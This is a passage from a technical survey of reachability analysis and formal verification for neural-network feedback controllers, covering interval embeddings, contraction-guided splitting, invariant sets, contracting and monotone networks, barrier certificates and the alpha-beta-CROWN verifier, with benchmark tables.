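Jafarpour and colleagues implemented both versions in a Python toolbox, ReachMM, and first tried them on a four-state model of a bicycle. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the bicycle towards the origin and around a circular obstacle. Over a 1.5-second horizon, bounding the network over the whole box was fastest but least accurate. Bounding it on each face took slightly longer and was more accurate. The interaction-based version was notably slower, and its boxes were tighter only at first, because the bounds on the Jacobian get worse as the boxes grow.

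They then compared run times with two tools that track the dependence between states in more elaborate ways. POLAR uses polynomials with an error interval, and JuliaReach combines such polynomials with zonotopes. The first three rows below come from a 2022 verification competition, and the rest are for a line of vehicles that follow a leader. In the vehicle rows, the ReachMM column gives run times for the face-by-face version.

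| Problem | ReachMM | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 s | 0.40 s | 1.39 s | 0.26 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 0.24 s | 43.7 s | not attempted |
| Oscillator with a rotating weight, 5 s | 5.59 s | 0.14 s | 0.69 s |
| 1 vehicle, 4 states | 0.30 s | 9.35 s | 0.22 s |
| 9 vehicles, 36 states | 0.57 s | 43.4 s | 59.9 s |
| 50 vehicles, 200 states | 2.42 s | 4,256 s | no result |

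ReachMM's running time grows about eightfold from 4 to 200 states, and POLAR's grows more than 450-fold. The interaction-based version gave tighter tubes for the vehicles but took 46 seconds with 200 states. The POLAR and JuliaReach runs left out the disturbances and the limit on acceleration, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to ReachMM. But only the leader has a neural network, and the other 49 vehicles follow a short formula, so the test shows that the method can handle a large plant but gives little evidence about large networks.

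To fit the oscillator's final box into the target, Jafarpour and colleagues had to intersect both versions of the bounds, use four corners, take very small time steps, and track x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as extra coordinates, which trims the corners off the box. ReachMM could not prove the required property on the competition's other benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to long time horizons, over which the excess width builds up.

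### What makes the boxes grow

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, used contraction theory to say how fast this happens. Let e(t) be the largest distance, in any coordinate, from a true trajectory to either of its bounds. Let m be the largest matrix measure of the embedding system's Jacobian over the region the tube covers. Their theorem states that

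e(t) ≤ e^(mt) e(0) + ((e^(mt) − 1)/m)(ℓ_u δ_N + ℓ_w δ_w).

Here δ_N is the verifier's error, the largest gap between the network's true command at a state and the verifier's bounds there. The number δ_w is the size of the disturbance's range, and ℓ_u and ℓ_w bound how strongly commands and disturbances affect the velocity. If m = 0, the fraction becomes t. The proof extends the earlier contraction estimate. The rate of change of e is at most m·e + ℓ_u δ_N + ℓ_w δ_w, and integrating this gives the formula.

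The error comes from the initial width of the box, the looseness of the network's bounds and the disturbance. All three contributions grow exponentially if the rate m is positive. If m is negative, the effect of the initial width dies out, and the error settles at no more than (ℓ_u δ_N + ℓ_w δ_w)/|m|.

The scalar loop dx/dt = x + N(x), where N(x) = −2x is written as two ReLUs, illustrates the terms. The linear bounds on N have slope −2, so m = 1 − 2 = −1. The verifier's error is r and there is no disturbance. The first term is e^(−t)r and the second is (1 − e^(−t))r, so their sum is always r. The embedding matches this exactly. At x = r the upper bound moves at r + (−2r + r) = 0, so the box keeps its width while the true set shrinks to a point.

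Cutting the box at 0 removes the problem completely. On [0, r], one ReLU is always on and the other is always off, so CROWN's bounds are exact and the box becomes [0, re^(−t)]. The same happens on the other side of 0. Splitting helps because smaller boxes start with a smaller e(0) and usually have a smaller δ_N too.

Computing m for a real controller is difficult, so Harapanahalli and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound, m ≤ m_plant + ℓ_u L, where m_plant is the measure for the plant's own embedding and L is a Lipschitz constant for the network's bounds. For the scalar loop this gives 1 + 1·2 = 3, which is the growth rate of the adversarial box. The bound can show contraction only when the plant contracts by itself at a rate greater than ℓ_u L, so it cannot show contraction when the controller has to stabilise an unstable plant.

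### Splitting where growth is fastest

Splitting the starting box evenly uses much of the computation on pieces that would have stayed small anyway. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead measure how much each piece grows as it moves. The user sets a maximum width ε_i for each coordinate, or infinity if that coordinate's width does not matter. This amounts to measuring boxes in a weighted infinity-norm with weights η_i = ε_i.

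The network updates its command at fixed times. Between two updates, the algorithm treats each box as follows:

1. It runs the embedding for a fraction γ of the interval and compares the new width with the old one.
2. It extrapolates this growth to the whole interval. If γ is 1/10 and the width has grown from 0.150 to 0.156, a factor of 1.04, the predicted factor is 1.04¹⁰ = 1.48 and the predicted width is 0.222.
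3. If this exceeds the limit, say 0.2, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval, halves the box in every coordinate and repeats the procedure on the pieces.
4. Otherwise it runs the embedding to the end of the interval.

The algorithm can also split a box with or without calling the verifier again on the pieces. Calling the verifier usually takes the most time, so the user can let small pieces reuse the linear bounds that CROWN computed for a larger box around them. This reduces the error from the initial width with little extra computation, but leaves the verifier's error unchanged. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) designs the network itself so that two forward passes are enough to bound its outputs, including over several time steps.

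Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a standard benchmark, the double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the network controls. The dynamics are linear and advance in steps of one time unit. Each tool bounded five steps, once with a fast setting and once with an accurate one. The area measures the final reachable set, so smaller is better.

| Tool | Fast: time | Fast: area | Accurate: time | Accurate: area |
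|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive splitting | 0.08 s | 0.10 | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, even splitting | 0.26 s | 0.15 | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, even splitting | 0.21 s | 0.15 | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, splitting guided by simulation | 0.91 s | 0.53 | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s | 0.54 | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

ReachLP works only for linear plants, and ReachLipBnB combines splitting with Lipschitz constants. Adaptive splitting has the best result in every column, but at the accurate setting it is only modestly more accurate than even splitting. Its results are also sensitive to implementation details. Jafarpour and colleagues ran adaptive splitting with the same settings on the same problem and reported areas of 0.062 and 0.0099, in 0.10 and 1.76 seconds. By those figures, the accurate setting only ties with ReachLP in area, though it is still faster.

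Adaptive splitting improved less on even splitting for a four-state vehicle with a neural controller. With a width limit of 0.2 on the two position coordinates, it reduced the volume of the final box from 1.99 to 1.69 and the running time from 1.85 to 1.58 seconds. When the verifier also ran on the smallest pieces, the volume was about 0.8 with either kind of splitting, and adaptive splitting took 3.3 seconds instead of 4.3. So most of the accuracy came from better bounds on the network, which required more verifier calls.

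Halving a box in each of its n coordinates produces 2ⁿ pieces: 4 for the double integrator, 16 for the vehicle and about 10⁶⁰ for the line of 50 vehicles, so splitting is practical only for small plants. The theorem also assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the algorithm holds each command until the next update, so the formula explains the algorithm's behavior but doesn't apply to it exactly.

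### Boxes that trajectories never leave

A tube ends at some final time. To guarantee safety forever, one looks for a forward-invariant set, which is a set that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, showed that a single evaluation of the embedding system can certify one. The test is whether the box initially shrinks or stands still on every side:

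dx̲_i/dt ≥ 0 and dx̄_i/dt ≤ 0 for every i.

The embedding's velocity for x̄_i is an upper bound on the true velocity of x_i over the whole face x_i = x̄_i. If it is not positive, no trajectory can cross that face outwards, and the other faces can be tested in the same way. When the bounds on the closed loop are tight, a box that fails this test on any face is not invariant. For a linear plant with a small ReLU network, a mixed-integer program can compute such tight bounds.

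In the earlier two-state example, the bounding method affects which boxes can be certified. For a box centred on 0 with half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂, adding the plant and controller before bounding them certifies every ratio ξ₁/ξ₂ from 0.5 to 2.5. Bounding the controller on each face certifies only ratios from 0.5 to 1.25. Bounding it over the whole box certifies none, even though the plant is stable without any controller.

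Once one box passes the test, running the embedding forwards gives many more invariant boxes. The embedding preserves the order of boxes, so a box that shrinks at the first instant keeps shrinking. The boxes converge to a smallest one, which every trajectory that starts in the first box approaches. For dx/dt = −x + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, any box [−r, r] with r above 0.1 passes the test, and the boxes shrink towards [−0.1, 0.1]. Running the embedding backwards enlarges the invariant set for as long as the test holds. Checking the signs of 2n numbers is much easier than finding the attracting equilibrium box that Coogan's 2020 result required.

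### Tilted boxes

For many mechanical systems no box can be invariant, however good the controller. A vehicle at the right-hand edge of its position interval may still be moving to the right, and it will cross the edge before the brakes stop it. Take a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂ under the feedback u = −2x₁ − 3x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 3x₂.

The system is stable, but on the face x₁ = ξ₁ the velocity can be as large as ξ₂, which is positive for any box with an interior.

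The problem disappears in the coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. The equations become dy₁/dt = −y₁ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂, so every box around 0 is invariant. In the original coordinates, such a box is a parallelogram whose slanted sides exclude states that are both far to the right and moving right at high speed.

Harapanahalli and colleagues do the same for neural controllers with any invertible matrix T and y = Tx. A box in y corresponds in x to a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. The network needs no special treatment, since T⁻¹ becomes an extra linear layer in front of it. For the plant, writing out the transformed equations and then applying interval arithmetic gives very loose bounds, so they bound the Jacobian in the original coordinates and multiply by T afterwards. They choose T by linearising the closed loop at its equilibrium and using the eigenvectors,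 as in the example.

They tested the method on two vehicles with eight states in all. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons controls the leader, the second vehicle follows by a simple rule, and small disturbances act on both. The linearised loop had eight negative real eigenvalues, between −0.93 and −6. Certifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 took 40 seconds. The first parallelotope keeps the leader within 0.06 units of its resting position, while the obstacles are 4 units away along each axis. The certificate therefore covers the vehicles only after they have arrived, and a tube is needed to cover them on the way there.

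A linear change of coordinates does not always yield an invariant box. For two states, an invariant parallelogram exists only if the imaginary part of the eigenvalues is no larger than the real part in absolute value. The earlier inward spiral, whose matrix has the rows (−1, 2) and (−2, −1), has eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, so it has no invariant parallelogram. The spiral turns so fast that the corners of any parallelogram swing out before they move in.

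### Following one trajectory

The contraction estimate gives a tube in another way, as a ball of changing size around a single simulated trajectory x*(t). This requires bounds on the Jacobian near x*. The usual bounds are valid for the difference between any two states in the region, but the tube only requires bounds on the difference between x* and another state.

*A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) exploits this with what it calls a mixed Jacobian, and Bullo and colleagues present a simplified version in their 2025 tutorial. Go from x* to another state x by changing one coordinate at a time, starting with the first. While coordinate j changes, the later coordinates still have their known values from x*. The jth column of the Jacobian therefore has to allow for uncertainty in the first j coordinates only. The result is a set of matrices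 M with

F(x) − F(x*) = M(x − x*),

and if μ(M) ≤ −c for all of them, x approaches x* at rate c. Interval software can compute the entries automatically.

The tutorial's example is a robot arm, a rotating rod with a mass that slides along it. The states are the angle q₁, the mass's distance from the pivot q₂, and their two speeds. The rod has mass 1 and length √3, the sliding mass is also 1, and the controller drives the angle to 2 and the distance to 1. The controller's gains for the angle are 2, so the derivative of the angular acceleration with respect to the angle is −2/(q₂² + 1). Suppose the simulated arm is at q₂ = 1 and the true q₂ may lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The ordinary Jacobian bounds this entry between −1.6 and −0.62. In the mixed Jacobian the entry is exactly −1, because q₂ comes after q₁ in the state order and so stays at its simulated value of 1.

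Bullo and colleagues plot the resulting ellipsoids for the arm but give no volumes or run times. In the plots, the ellipsoids from the mixed Jacobian are clearly smaller. The gain depends on the order of the coordinates, because the last column does not benefit.

All these methods fix the shape of the set in advance and let only its size change. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) lets the shape change too. The state of its embedding consists of a centre, a list of numbers that describe the shape, and the offsets of the set's boundaries. The user may let the shape change in any way, because the embedding adjusts the offsets so that the set still contains every trajectory, and one simulation is still enough.

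*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (2025) applies the idea to sets of the form ‖α(z − x*)‖ ≤ ρ, where the matrix α sets the shape and ρ the size. If α is constant, this gives the earlier contraction estimates. If α varies over time, choosing how it changes is a control problem, which the paper solves numerically to find the tightest sets.

In a linear system dx/dt = Ax, if α changes according to dα/dt = −αA, then α(z − x*) stays constant along every trajectory, so ρ never has to grow and the set is exact. For the inward spiral, a square that starts around 0 turns and shrinks with the states, instead of growing like the upright box. In a nonlinear system, if α follows the linearization along x*, only the departure from linear behavior makes ρ grow.

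### Loops that do not contract

Boxes grow without limit when the embedding does not contract, which is the obvious objection to the whole approach. Splitting the starting box only postpones the problem. Offsetting growth by a factor of e^(mt) requires cutting every side into e^(mt) parts. With four states, m = 1 and t = 5, this produces almost 500 million boxes.

How serious this is depends on why m is positive. In the spiral, the loop is stable and the growth comes from the shape of the boxes, so a moving shape removes it. In the scalar loop with an adversarial controller, the growth comes from discarding the slope of the network, and linear bounds remove it. But if nearby trajectories of the real system separate exponentially, the reachable set grows too, and no bounding method can prevent that, so the remaining option is to change the controller.

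Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller so that the feedback loop contracts. They replace the infinity-norm with a Euclidean norm, weighted by a full matrix that a second network computes from the state. The training loss includes CROWN-style bounds on the contraction condition over an entire region of states, so when the loss reaches zero, the whole region provably satisfies the condition. Earlier methods checked sampled states and used Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps between them, which takes far too many samples in ten dimensions.

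Much of the work lies in keeping the bounds tight, because interval arithmetic treats repeated copies of a quantity as independent. In one dimension, let θ be the weight, θ' its rate of change along trajectories, J the slope of the closed loop and c the desired rate. The standard condition is that

θ²J + Jθ² + θθ' + θ'θ + 2cθ² ≤ 0,

and the same expression can be written as 2θ(θ' + θ(J + c)). With θ in [0.5, 1], θ' in [−2, −1.5], J in [−1, 1] and c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for the first form and [−5, 0] for the second. Only the second proves contraction.

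With n states, the condition concerns an n-by-n matrix whose entries are known only to lie in intervals. Checking every combination of extreme entries would mean more than 10³⁰ cases for ten states. A 1994 theorem by Rohn reduces this to 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024, which a graphics card can examine in parallel. A faster test would use the matrix M from the infinity-norm theory, which replaces off-diagonal entries by their absolute values, but some simple matrices that satisfy the Euclidean condition fail this test. For example, if every entry of a three-by-three matrix is −1, its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, but M has an eigenvalue of 1.

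The main example is a quadrotor with ten states. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and produced a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region extends 10 units from the centre in each position coordinate and 5 in each velocity, with the roll and pitch angles limited to 22.5 degrees. The controller evaluates its network only twice per command when following a planned route.

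The guaranteed rate is 0.1 per unit of time, measured in the learned norm. That norm can weigh some directions about seven times as heavily as others, so the ordinary distance between two trajectories could grow by a factor of seven before it shrinks, and it is guaranteed to return to its initial value only after about 20 time units. The region is not proved invariant, and the guarantee applies only while the trajectories and the shortest path between them, measured in the learned norm, stay inside it. In simulations, some trajectories left the region, then came back and settled on the planned route, but the guarantee does not cover the time they spent outside.

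## 2025 and 2026: networks designed to contract or to preserve order

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov had to compute verified bounds throughout training because the form of their controller did not guarantee that the loop would contract. The alternative is to build contraction into the weights, so that every network training can produce has this property. NEMON did this in 2021 with the infinity-norm condition. In 2026, some researchers looked for larger classes of contracting networks, while others built networks that preserve the order of their inputs, which makes an output box easy to compute.

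### A sharper Euclidean condition

*Contracting Neural Networks* studies the differential equation behind implicit networks, dx/dt = −x + Φ(Ax + Bu), and measures the difference v between two states with the norm √(vᵀPv), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If P is diagonal, this is a Euclidean norm with one weight per neuron. Otherwise the norm also includes products of different entries of v, and its unit ball is a tilted ellipsoid.

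Let s be the difference between the activations' outputs at the two states. The activations have slopes between 0 and 1, so each s_i lies between 0 and (Av)_i, and therefore

s_i((Av)_i − s_i) ≥ 0.

The difference v changes at the rate −v + s. To prove contraction at rate c, it is enough to find positive numbers q_i for which

vᵀP(−v + s) + Σ q_i s_i((Av)_i − s_i) ≤ −c vᵀPv

for all vectors v and s. The sum is never negative for differences that can occur in the network, so dropping it leaves a valid inequality. Both sides are quadratic in v and s, so the inequality holds exactly when the following matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Q is the diagonal matrix of the numbers q_i.

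| | v | s |
|---|---|---|
| v | −2(1 − c)P | P + AᵀQ |
| s | P + QA | −2Q |

For given A and c, the entries are linear in P and Q, so this is a linear matrix inequality, and a convex solver can decide whether suitable P and Q exist. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) call the condition sharp because combining the slope inequalities in this way cannot give a weaker condition. An exact test would need 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n neurons. But for symmetric A the condition is exact, and the network contracts if and only if the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1.

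Both papers give eight versions of the condition, one for each combination of time (continuous or discrete), activation slopes (from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1) and network type (the original or the Hopfield network, which applies the activation before the weights). For one neuron with self-weight a, continuous time and slopes from 0 to 1 require only a < 1, while every other combination of time and slopes requires −1 < a < 1. For networks of any size, moving from discrete to continuous time never shrinks the set of allowed matrices, and neither does ruling out negative slopes. A matrix satisfies a Hopfield condition exactly when its transpose satisfies the corresponding condition for the original type.

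### What each condition admits

The Euclidean condition is much more permissive for neurons that inhibit one another. In a network of 100 neurons, where each inhibits itself with strength 2 and every other neuron with strength 1, the largest eigenvalue of A is −1, so the linear matrix inequality certifies contraction at rate 1. The infinity-norm measure adds the strengths of the 99 incoming connections and subtracts 2 for self-inhibition. This gives 97 even with the best norm weights, far above the limit of 1.

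The comparison can also go the other way. Let A have the rows (−a, −k) and (k, −a), so that two neurons form a loop of strength k and each inhibits itself with strength a. The infinity-norm condition requires k < 1 + a, and the Euclidean condition requires k < 2√(1 + a).

| Self-inhibition a | Limit on k, infinity-norm | Limit on k, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 6 |

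*Contracting Neural Networks* describes its set of matrices as the largest known for this model, but the last row shows that it does not contain the whole 2021 set. With a = 8 and k = 7, the network contracts at rate 1 in the infinity-norm but not in any weighted Euclidean norm. When the first neuron is on and the second is off, a difference between two trajectories in the second neuron drives the difference in the first with strength 7, while the difference in the first decays at rate 9. The larger of the two differences still shrinks, but their Euclidean length can grow. Reweighting the neurons to prevent this makes the growth worse when the first neuron is off and the second is on.

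These loops satisfy Winston and Kolter's older Euclidean condition for every k, but that condition guarantees only that the equilibrium exists and is unique. Gokhale and colleagues show that the differential equation does not contract in any weighted Euclidean norm when a = 0 and k = 4.

The choice of norm also affects which bounds are available. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) doesn't satisfy the infinity-norm condition, but it satisfies the new Euclidean condition with a contraction rate of 0.29. Its embedded network still had two solutions for a single known input. Euclidean contraction therefore doesn't guarantee that the embedded network is well-posed, and the bound it provides is an ellipsoid.

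Turning an ellipsoid back into a box introduces a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. How much this loosens the bound depends on the network. If the network copies its input, the box is √d times too wide in every coordinate. But if the network outputs (u₁ + … + u_d)/√d, the bound is exact, because the output can change by ε√d when each input changes by ε.

The Euclidean condition also takes more work to check. For 100 neurons, P and Q contain 5,150 unknowns, and the matrix in the test has 200 rows. Checking the infinity-norm condition means solving 100 ordinary inequalities in 100 unknown weights, or computing one eigenvalue.

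### Contracting weights in practice

During training, a formula can replace the solver. *Contracting Neural Networks* proves that A satisfies the condition exactly when it has the form

A = 2√(1 − c) Q^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P,

where S is any matrix that never lengthens a vector. Training can adjust an unrestricted matrix X and set S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2). It can obtain P and Q from unrestricted numbers in a similar way. For one neuron, with r = p/q, the formula becomes a = 2√(1 − c)·s√r − r. Its largest value is 1 − c, and it has no lower limit. The term −Q⁻¹P plays the part of the self-inhibition in NEMON's formula, but it can also contain inhibition between neurons.

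The experiments extend this formula by letting the weights depend on the input u, giving x = Φ(A(u)x + B(u)). Separate networks compute the free parameters from u, so A(u) satisfies the condition for every image. With fixed weights, the equilibrium has one Lipschitz constant for all inputs. Input-dependent weights let the equilibrium be steep in some regions and flat in others, so a network of the same size can represent more functions.

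| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revay and colleagues, 2020 | 98.2% | 71.6% | not given |
| Winston and Kolter, 2020 | 99.1% (84,000 parameters) | 74.0% (172,000) | 82.0% (854,000) |
| Input-dependent contracting network | 99.33% (89,000) | 78.27% (134,000) | 82.30% (134,000) |

The most impressive result is in the last column, where the new network matches Winston and Kolter's with less than a sixth of the parameters. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the sharper condition from that of the input-dependent weights, and the results only cover accuracy on unperturbed images. Computing a box for such a network would be harder than before, because A varies over the input box.

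### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

A contracting network can also serve as a model of a plant. Often the controller receives only some measurements, and a second system, called an observer, estimates the full state from them. The separation principle allows engineers to design the controller and the observer independently for linear plants, but it does not hold in general for nonlinear plants.

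Gokhale and colleagues prove a version for contracting systems. Suppose that the plant would contract to an equilibrium x* at rate c_K if the controller saw the true state x, and that the observer contracts at rate c_O. The observer must also follow the plant exactly whenever its estimate z is correct. Its error then shrinks like e^(−c_O t), and the state satisfies

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ e^(−c_K t)‖x(0) − x*‖ + ℓβ(t)‖z(0) − x(0)‖

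β(t) = (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t)) / (c_K − c_O).

The constant ℓ is the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for the controller's response to the estimate and one for the plant's response to the command. If c_K = 1 and c_O = 3, β rises from 0 to 0.19 at t = 0.55 and then decays toward 0. The combined system does not have to contract, and the plant may be unstable without control.

If the plant model is a network of the form above, feedback u = Kx changes its matrix to A + BK. An observer with gain H has the matrix A − HC. The closed loop and the observer are both networks of the original type, so linear matrix inequalities can find K and H. When the model is slightly wrong, the errors settle at a level proportional to the mismatch. In a related test, *Contracting Neural Networks* fitted a network of eight tanh neurons to a two-tank benchmark and designed a controller that made the output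 follow a changing target. These guarantees concern convergence, so a safety limit on a single coordinate would again require converting an ellipsoid into a box.

### Two evaluations for an output box

A network that preserves order gives output boxes more directly. If a feedforward network has no negative weights and its activations never decrease, raising any input cannot lower any output. Every output for inputs between u̲ and ū then lies between f(u̲) and f(ū). The box is tight because the network attains both bounds, and computing it takes two evaluations of the network.

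Few useful functions only increase. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, published in October 2026, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff therefore build f as the difference g − h of two order-preserving networks. The bounds are

y̲ = g(u̲) − h(ū)

ȳ = g(ū) − h(u̲).

This is the oldest kind of decomposition function, but here the decomposition is learned during training. The choice matters because different splits of the same function can give different bounds. For example, f(u) = 1 − |u − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as u goes from 0 to 2. Writing f = g − h with g(u) = u and h(u) = 2·max(u − 1, 0) gives the bounds [−2, 2], while g(u) = min(u, 1) and h(u) = max(u − 1, 0) give [−1, 1].

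No other split gives a narrower box. For each output, the width of the box is the rise in g plus the rise in h, and together these must cover every rise and fall of f. The width is therefore at least the total variation of f, the largest sum of absolute changes along any path on which no input decreases. Some pair g and h always attains this minimum. In the example, the total variation is 2 and the true range has width 1, so even the best split gives a box twice as wide as the true range. For f(u) = u₁ − u₂ on the unit square, the total variation and the true width are both 2, so the best split gives a tight box.

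The training loss adds β times the width of the box to the squared prediction error. Computing it requires three evaluations per example and no verifier. Fingerhut and colleagues tested it on a wavy function of one input with six turning points, and on a model of two connected water tanks. Without the penalty, the boxes were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as wide as the range of sampled outputs. With β = 0.01, the ratio fell to 1.024 for the wavy function and 1.000 for the tanks, with almost no change in accuracy. A penalty 100 times as large flattened the function, and the share of the tanks' variance that the network explained fell from 99.98% to 86.5%.

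The paper's claim that the design does not sacrifice accuracy is somewhat generous. The share of variance explained was at most about one percentage point lower than with unrestricted networks, but for the wavy function with four layers, it fell from 99.98% to 98.95%, so the unexplained share was about 50 times as large. The unexplained share roughly doubled for a pendulum and barely changed for the tanks.

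The boxes stayed fairly tight with more inputs. With 20 inputs, all uncertain by 0.5, they were 7% too wide, compared with 77% for zonotopes on an unrestricted network. With 100 inputs, the boxes were reportedly 17% too wide and the zonotopes too wide by a factor of 360, but this second comparison means little because the unrestricted network had not learned the function well.

Over repeated time steps, the boxes for the tanks stayed close to the sampled states, while zonotopes propagated through an unrestricted eight-layer network grew without limit. The tanks are a favourable case because the real system preserves order. The boxes were 8% too wide when the network was trained to predict the next state and 37% too wide when it was trained to predict the change in the state, which need not be monotone.

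### Certificates for very large monotone systems

In November 2026, Alavi and colleagues continued work their group had begun in 2025, using order-preserving networks to compute barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function V that proves a plant never reaches an unsafe state. V must be at most δ at every starting state and above δ at every unsafe state, and no step may lead from V ≤ δ to V > δ. They know only that the plant preserves order, and they have a simulator that computes its next state f(x, w) for any state x and disturbance w.

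The unsafe set must have the property that raising any coordinate of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, as with too many cars on a road. For such sets, they proved that a monotone plant is safe if and only if a monotone certificate exists. This makes it possible to check whole boxes of states at their corners:

- for a box of starting states, V must be at most δ at the upper corner;
- for a box of unsafe states, V must be above δ at the lower corner;
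- for every box, if V ≤ δ at the lower corner x̲, then V must be at most δ at f(x̄, w̄), where x̄ is the upper corner and w̄ the largest disturbance.

The last check covers every state z in the box. If V(z) ≤ δ, then V(x̲) ≤ δ because x̲ ≤ z, so the check gives V(f(x̄, w̄)) ≤ δ. Since f(z, w) is no larger than f(x̄, w̄), V(f(z, w)) ≤ δ as well. A generalised version uses K consecutive steps instead of one, which allows larger boxes.

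A network with ReLU activations and no negative weights can represent only convex functions. Alavi and colleagues instead take maxima of increasing linear functions of the state, pass each maximum through a small increasing network, and return the smallest result. They proved that such networks can approximate any sufficiently smooth increasing function. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, because every check then holds. If the loss does not reach zero, the algorithm refines the boxes and tries again.

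| System | States | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 107 | 10 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Ribosome movement | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |

Two rival methods certified the population model with two states, but neither could certify it with three states within 12 hours. They did not use monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much assuming it helps. The method also could not certify the traffic model or the 2,000-state population model within 12 hours when either of two earlier monotone designs replaced its network.

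All the query counts in the table equal n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of states. The count grows linearly with n only if the number of boxes stays fixed. A traffic model with two states needed 103,000 boxes when the algorithm looked only one step ahead. For many of these safety problems, a single simulation from the upper corner of the starting box, with every disturbance at its maximum, bounds all trajectories for as long as it runs. The certificate extends the guarantee to unlimited time, and in the control problems the method also trains a controller. There is no loss of accuracy to measure because V doesn't predict anything, but training may never find a valid certificate.

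### Boxes beside linear relaxations

An ordinary network needs no weight restrictions if a verifier can bound it well enough. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a May 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, describes alpha-beta-CROWN, which they regard as the state-of-the-art verifier. It extends CROWN, whose linear bounds kept track of the controller's slope in the feedback loops above.

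The calculation runs backwards from the output, so it keeps the dependence between neurons that a box discards. In the steering example, it rewrites y = x₁ − x₂ as u₁ + 2u₂ before computing any interval, so it finds the exact range.

When the input z of a ReLU can be positive or negative, the lower of CROWN's two lines can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. The absolute value, y = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) for u in [−1, 1], shows why α is worth optimising. If α is 1 for one ReLU and 0 for the other, the lower bound on y is −1. If α is the same for both, the two lower lines cancel and the lower bound is 0. The upper lines add up to 1, so both bounds are then exact.

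If the bound is still inconclusive, branch and bound splits the input box and repeats the calculation on the pieces. A common rule is to split the coordinate whose width times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program usually attacks the network first, then tries one bound without splitting, and splits only if both fail. If time runs out, it reports that the answer is unknown.

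The method can handle an entire control problem because it can bound a plant, a controller and a certificate as one function, along with their derivatives. It still starts from a box, so to check a condition only where V(x) ≤ ρ, for example, engineers choose a box around that region and verify that every point in the box satisfies either V(x) > ρ or the condition.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the lines for each ReLU depend on bounds for its argument, and running a separate backward pass for each neuron gives the tightest bounds. With κ layers of n neurons, the work grows as n³κ², compared with n²κ for two evaluations. Fingerhut and colleagues measured the difference on their networks for the wavy function, trained without the width penalty. The tightness entries are the computed width divided by the width of the sampled outputs.

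| | Two evaluations | CROWN | CROWN with optimised α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness, 2 layers | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| Tightness, 4 layers | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| Tightness, 8 layers | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 |
| Time per box, 8 layers | 0.21 ms | 53.8 ms | 4,330 ms |

Interval bound propagation gives the same boxes as the two evaluations, because without negative weights it keeps lower and upper bounds separate until the final subtraction. It took 2.35 ms, about 11 times as long, but much of that may be software overhead. The design's advantage is therefore that it makes the crude interval box accurate. On a shallow network without the width penalty, the box was not accurate, and CROWN's bounds were far tighter.

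A linear-relaxation verifier is the better choice for a single safety proof that engineers can compute in advance, because four seconds is a short wait for an almost exact bound. But training needs new bounds at every update, and interval bounds have often trained better networks than tighter ones. Speed also matters for sweeps. At the times in the table, a million boxes would take three and a half minutes with two evaluations each, 15 hours with CROWN and 50 days with optimised α. A controller that acts 100 times a second has 10 ms for each decision, which is long enough to compute interval bounds but too short for either version of CROWN on that machine. When interval bounds are too loose to settle a case, engineers can run a slower verifier on that case alone.

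Implicit networks are another exception. The verifier of Li and colleagues accepts functions defined as graphs without loops, in which each value depends only on earlier ones. An equilibrium does not fit this definition, but the embedded network bounds it directly.
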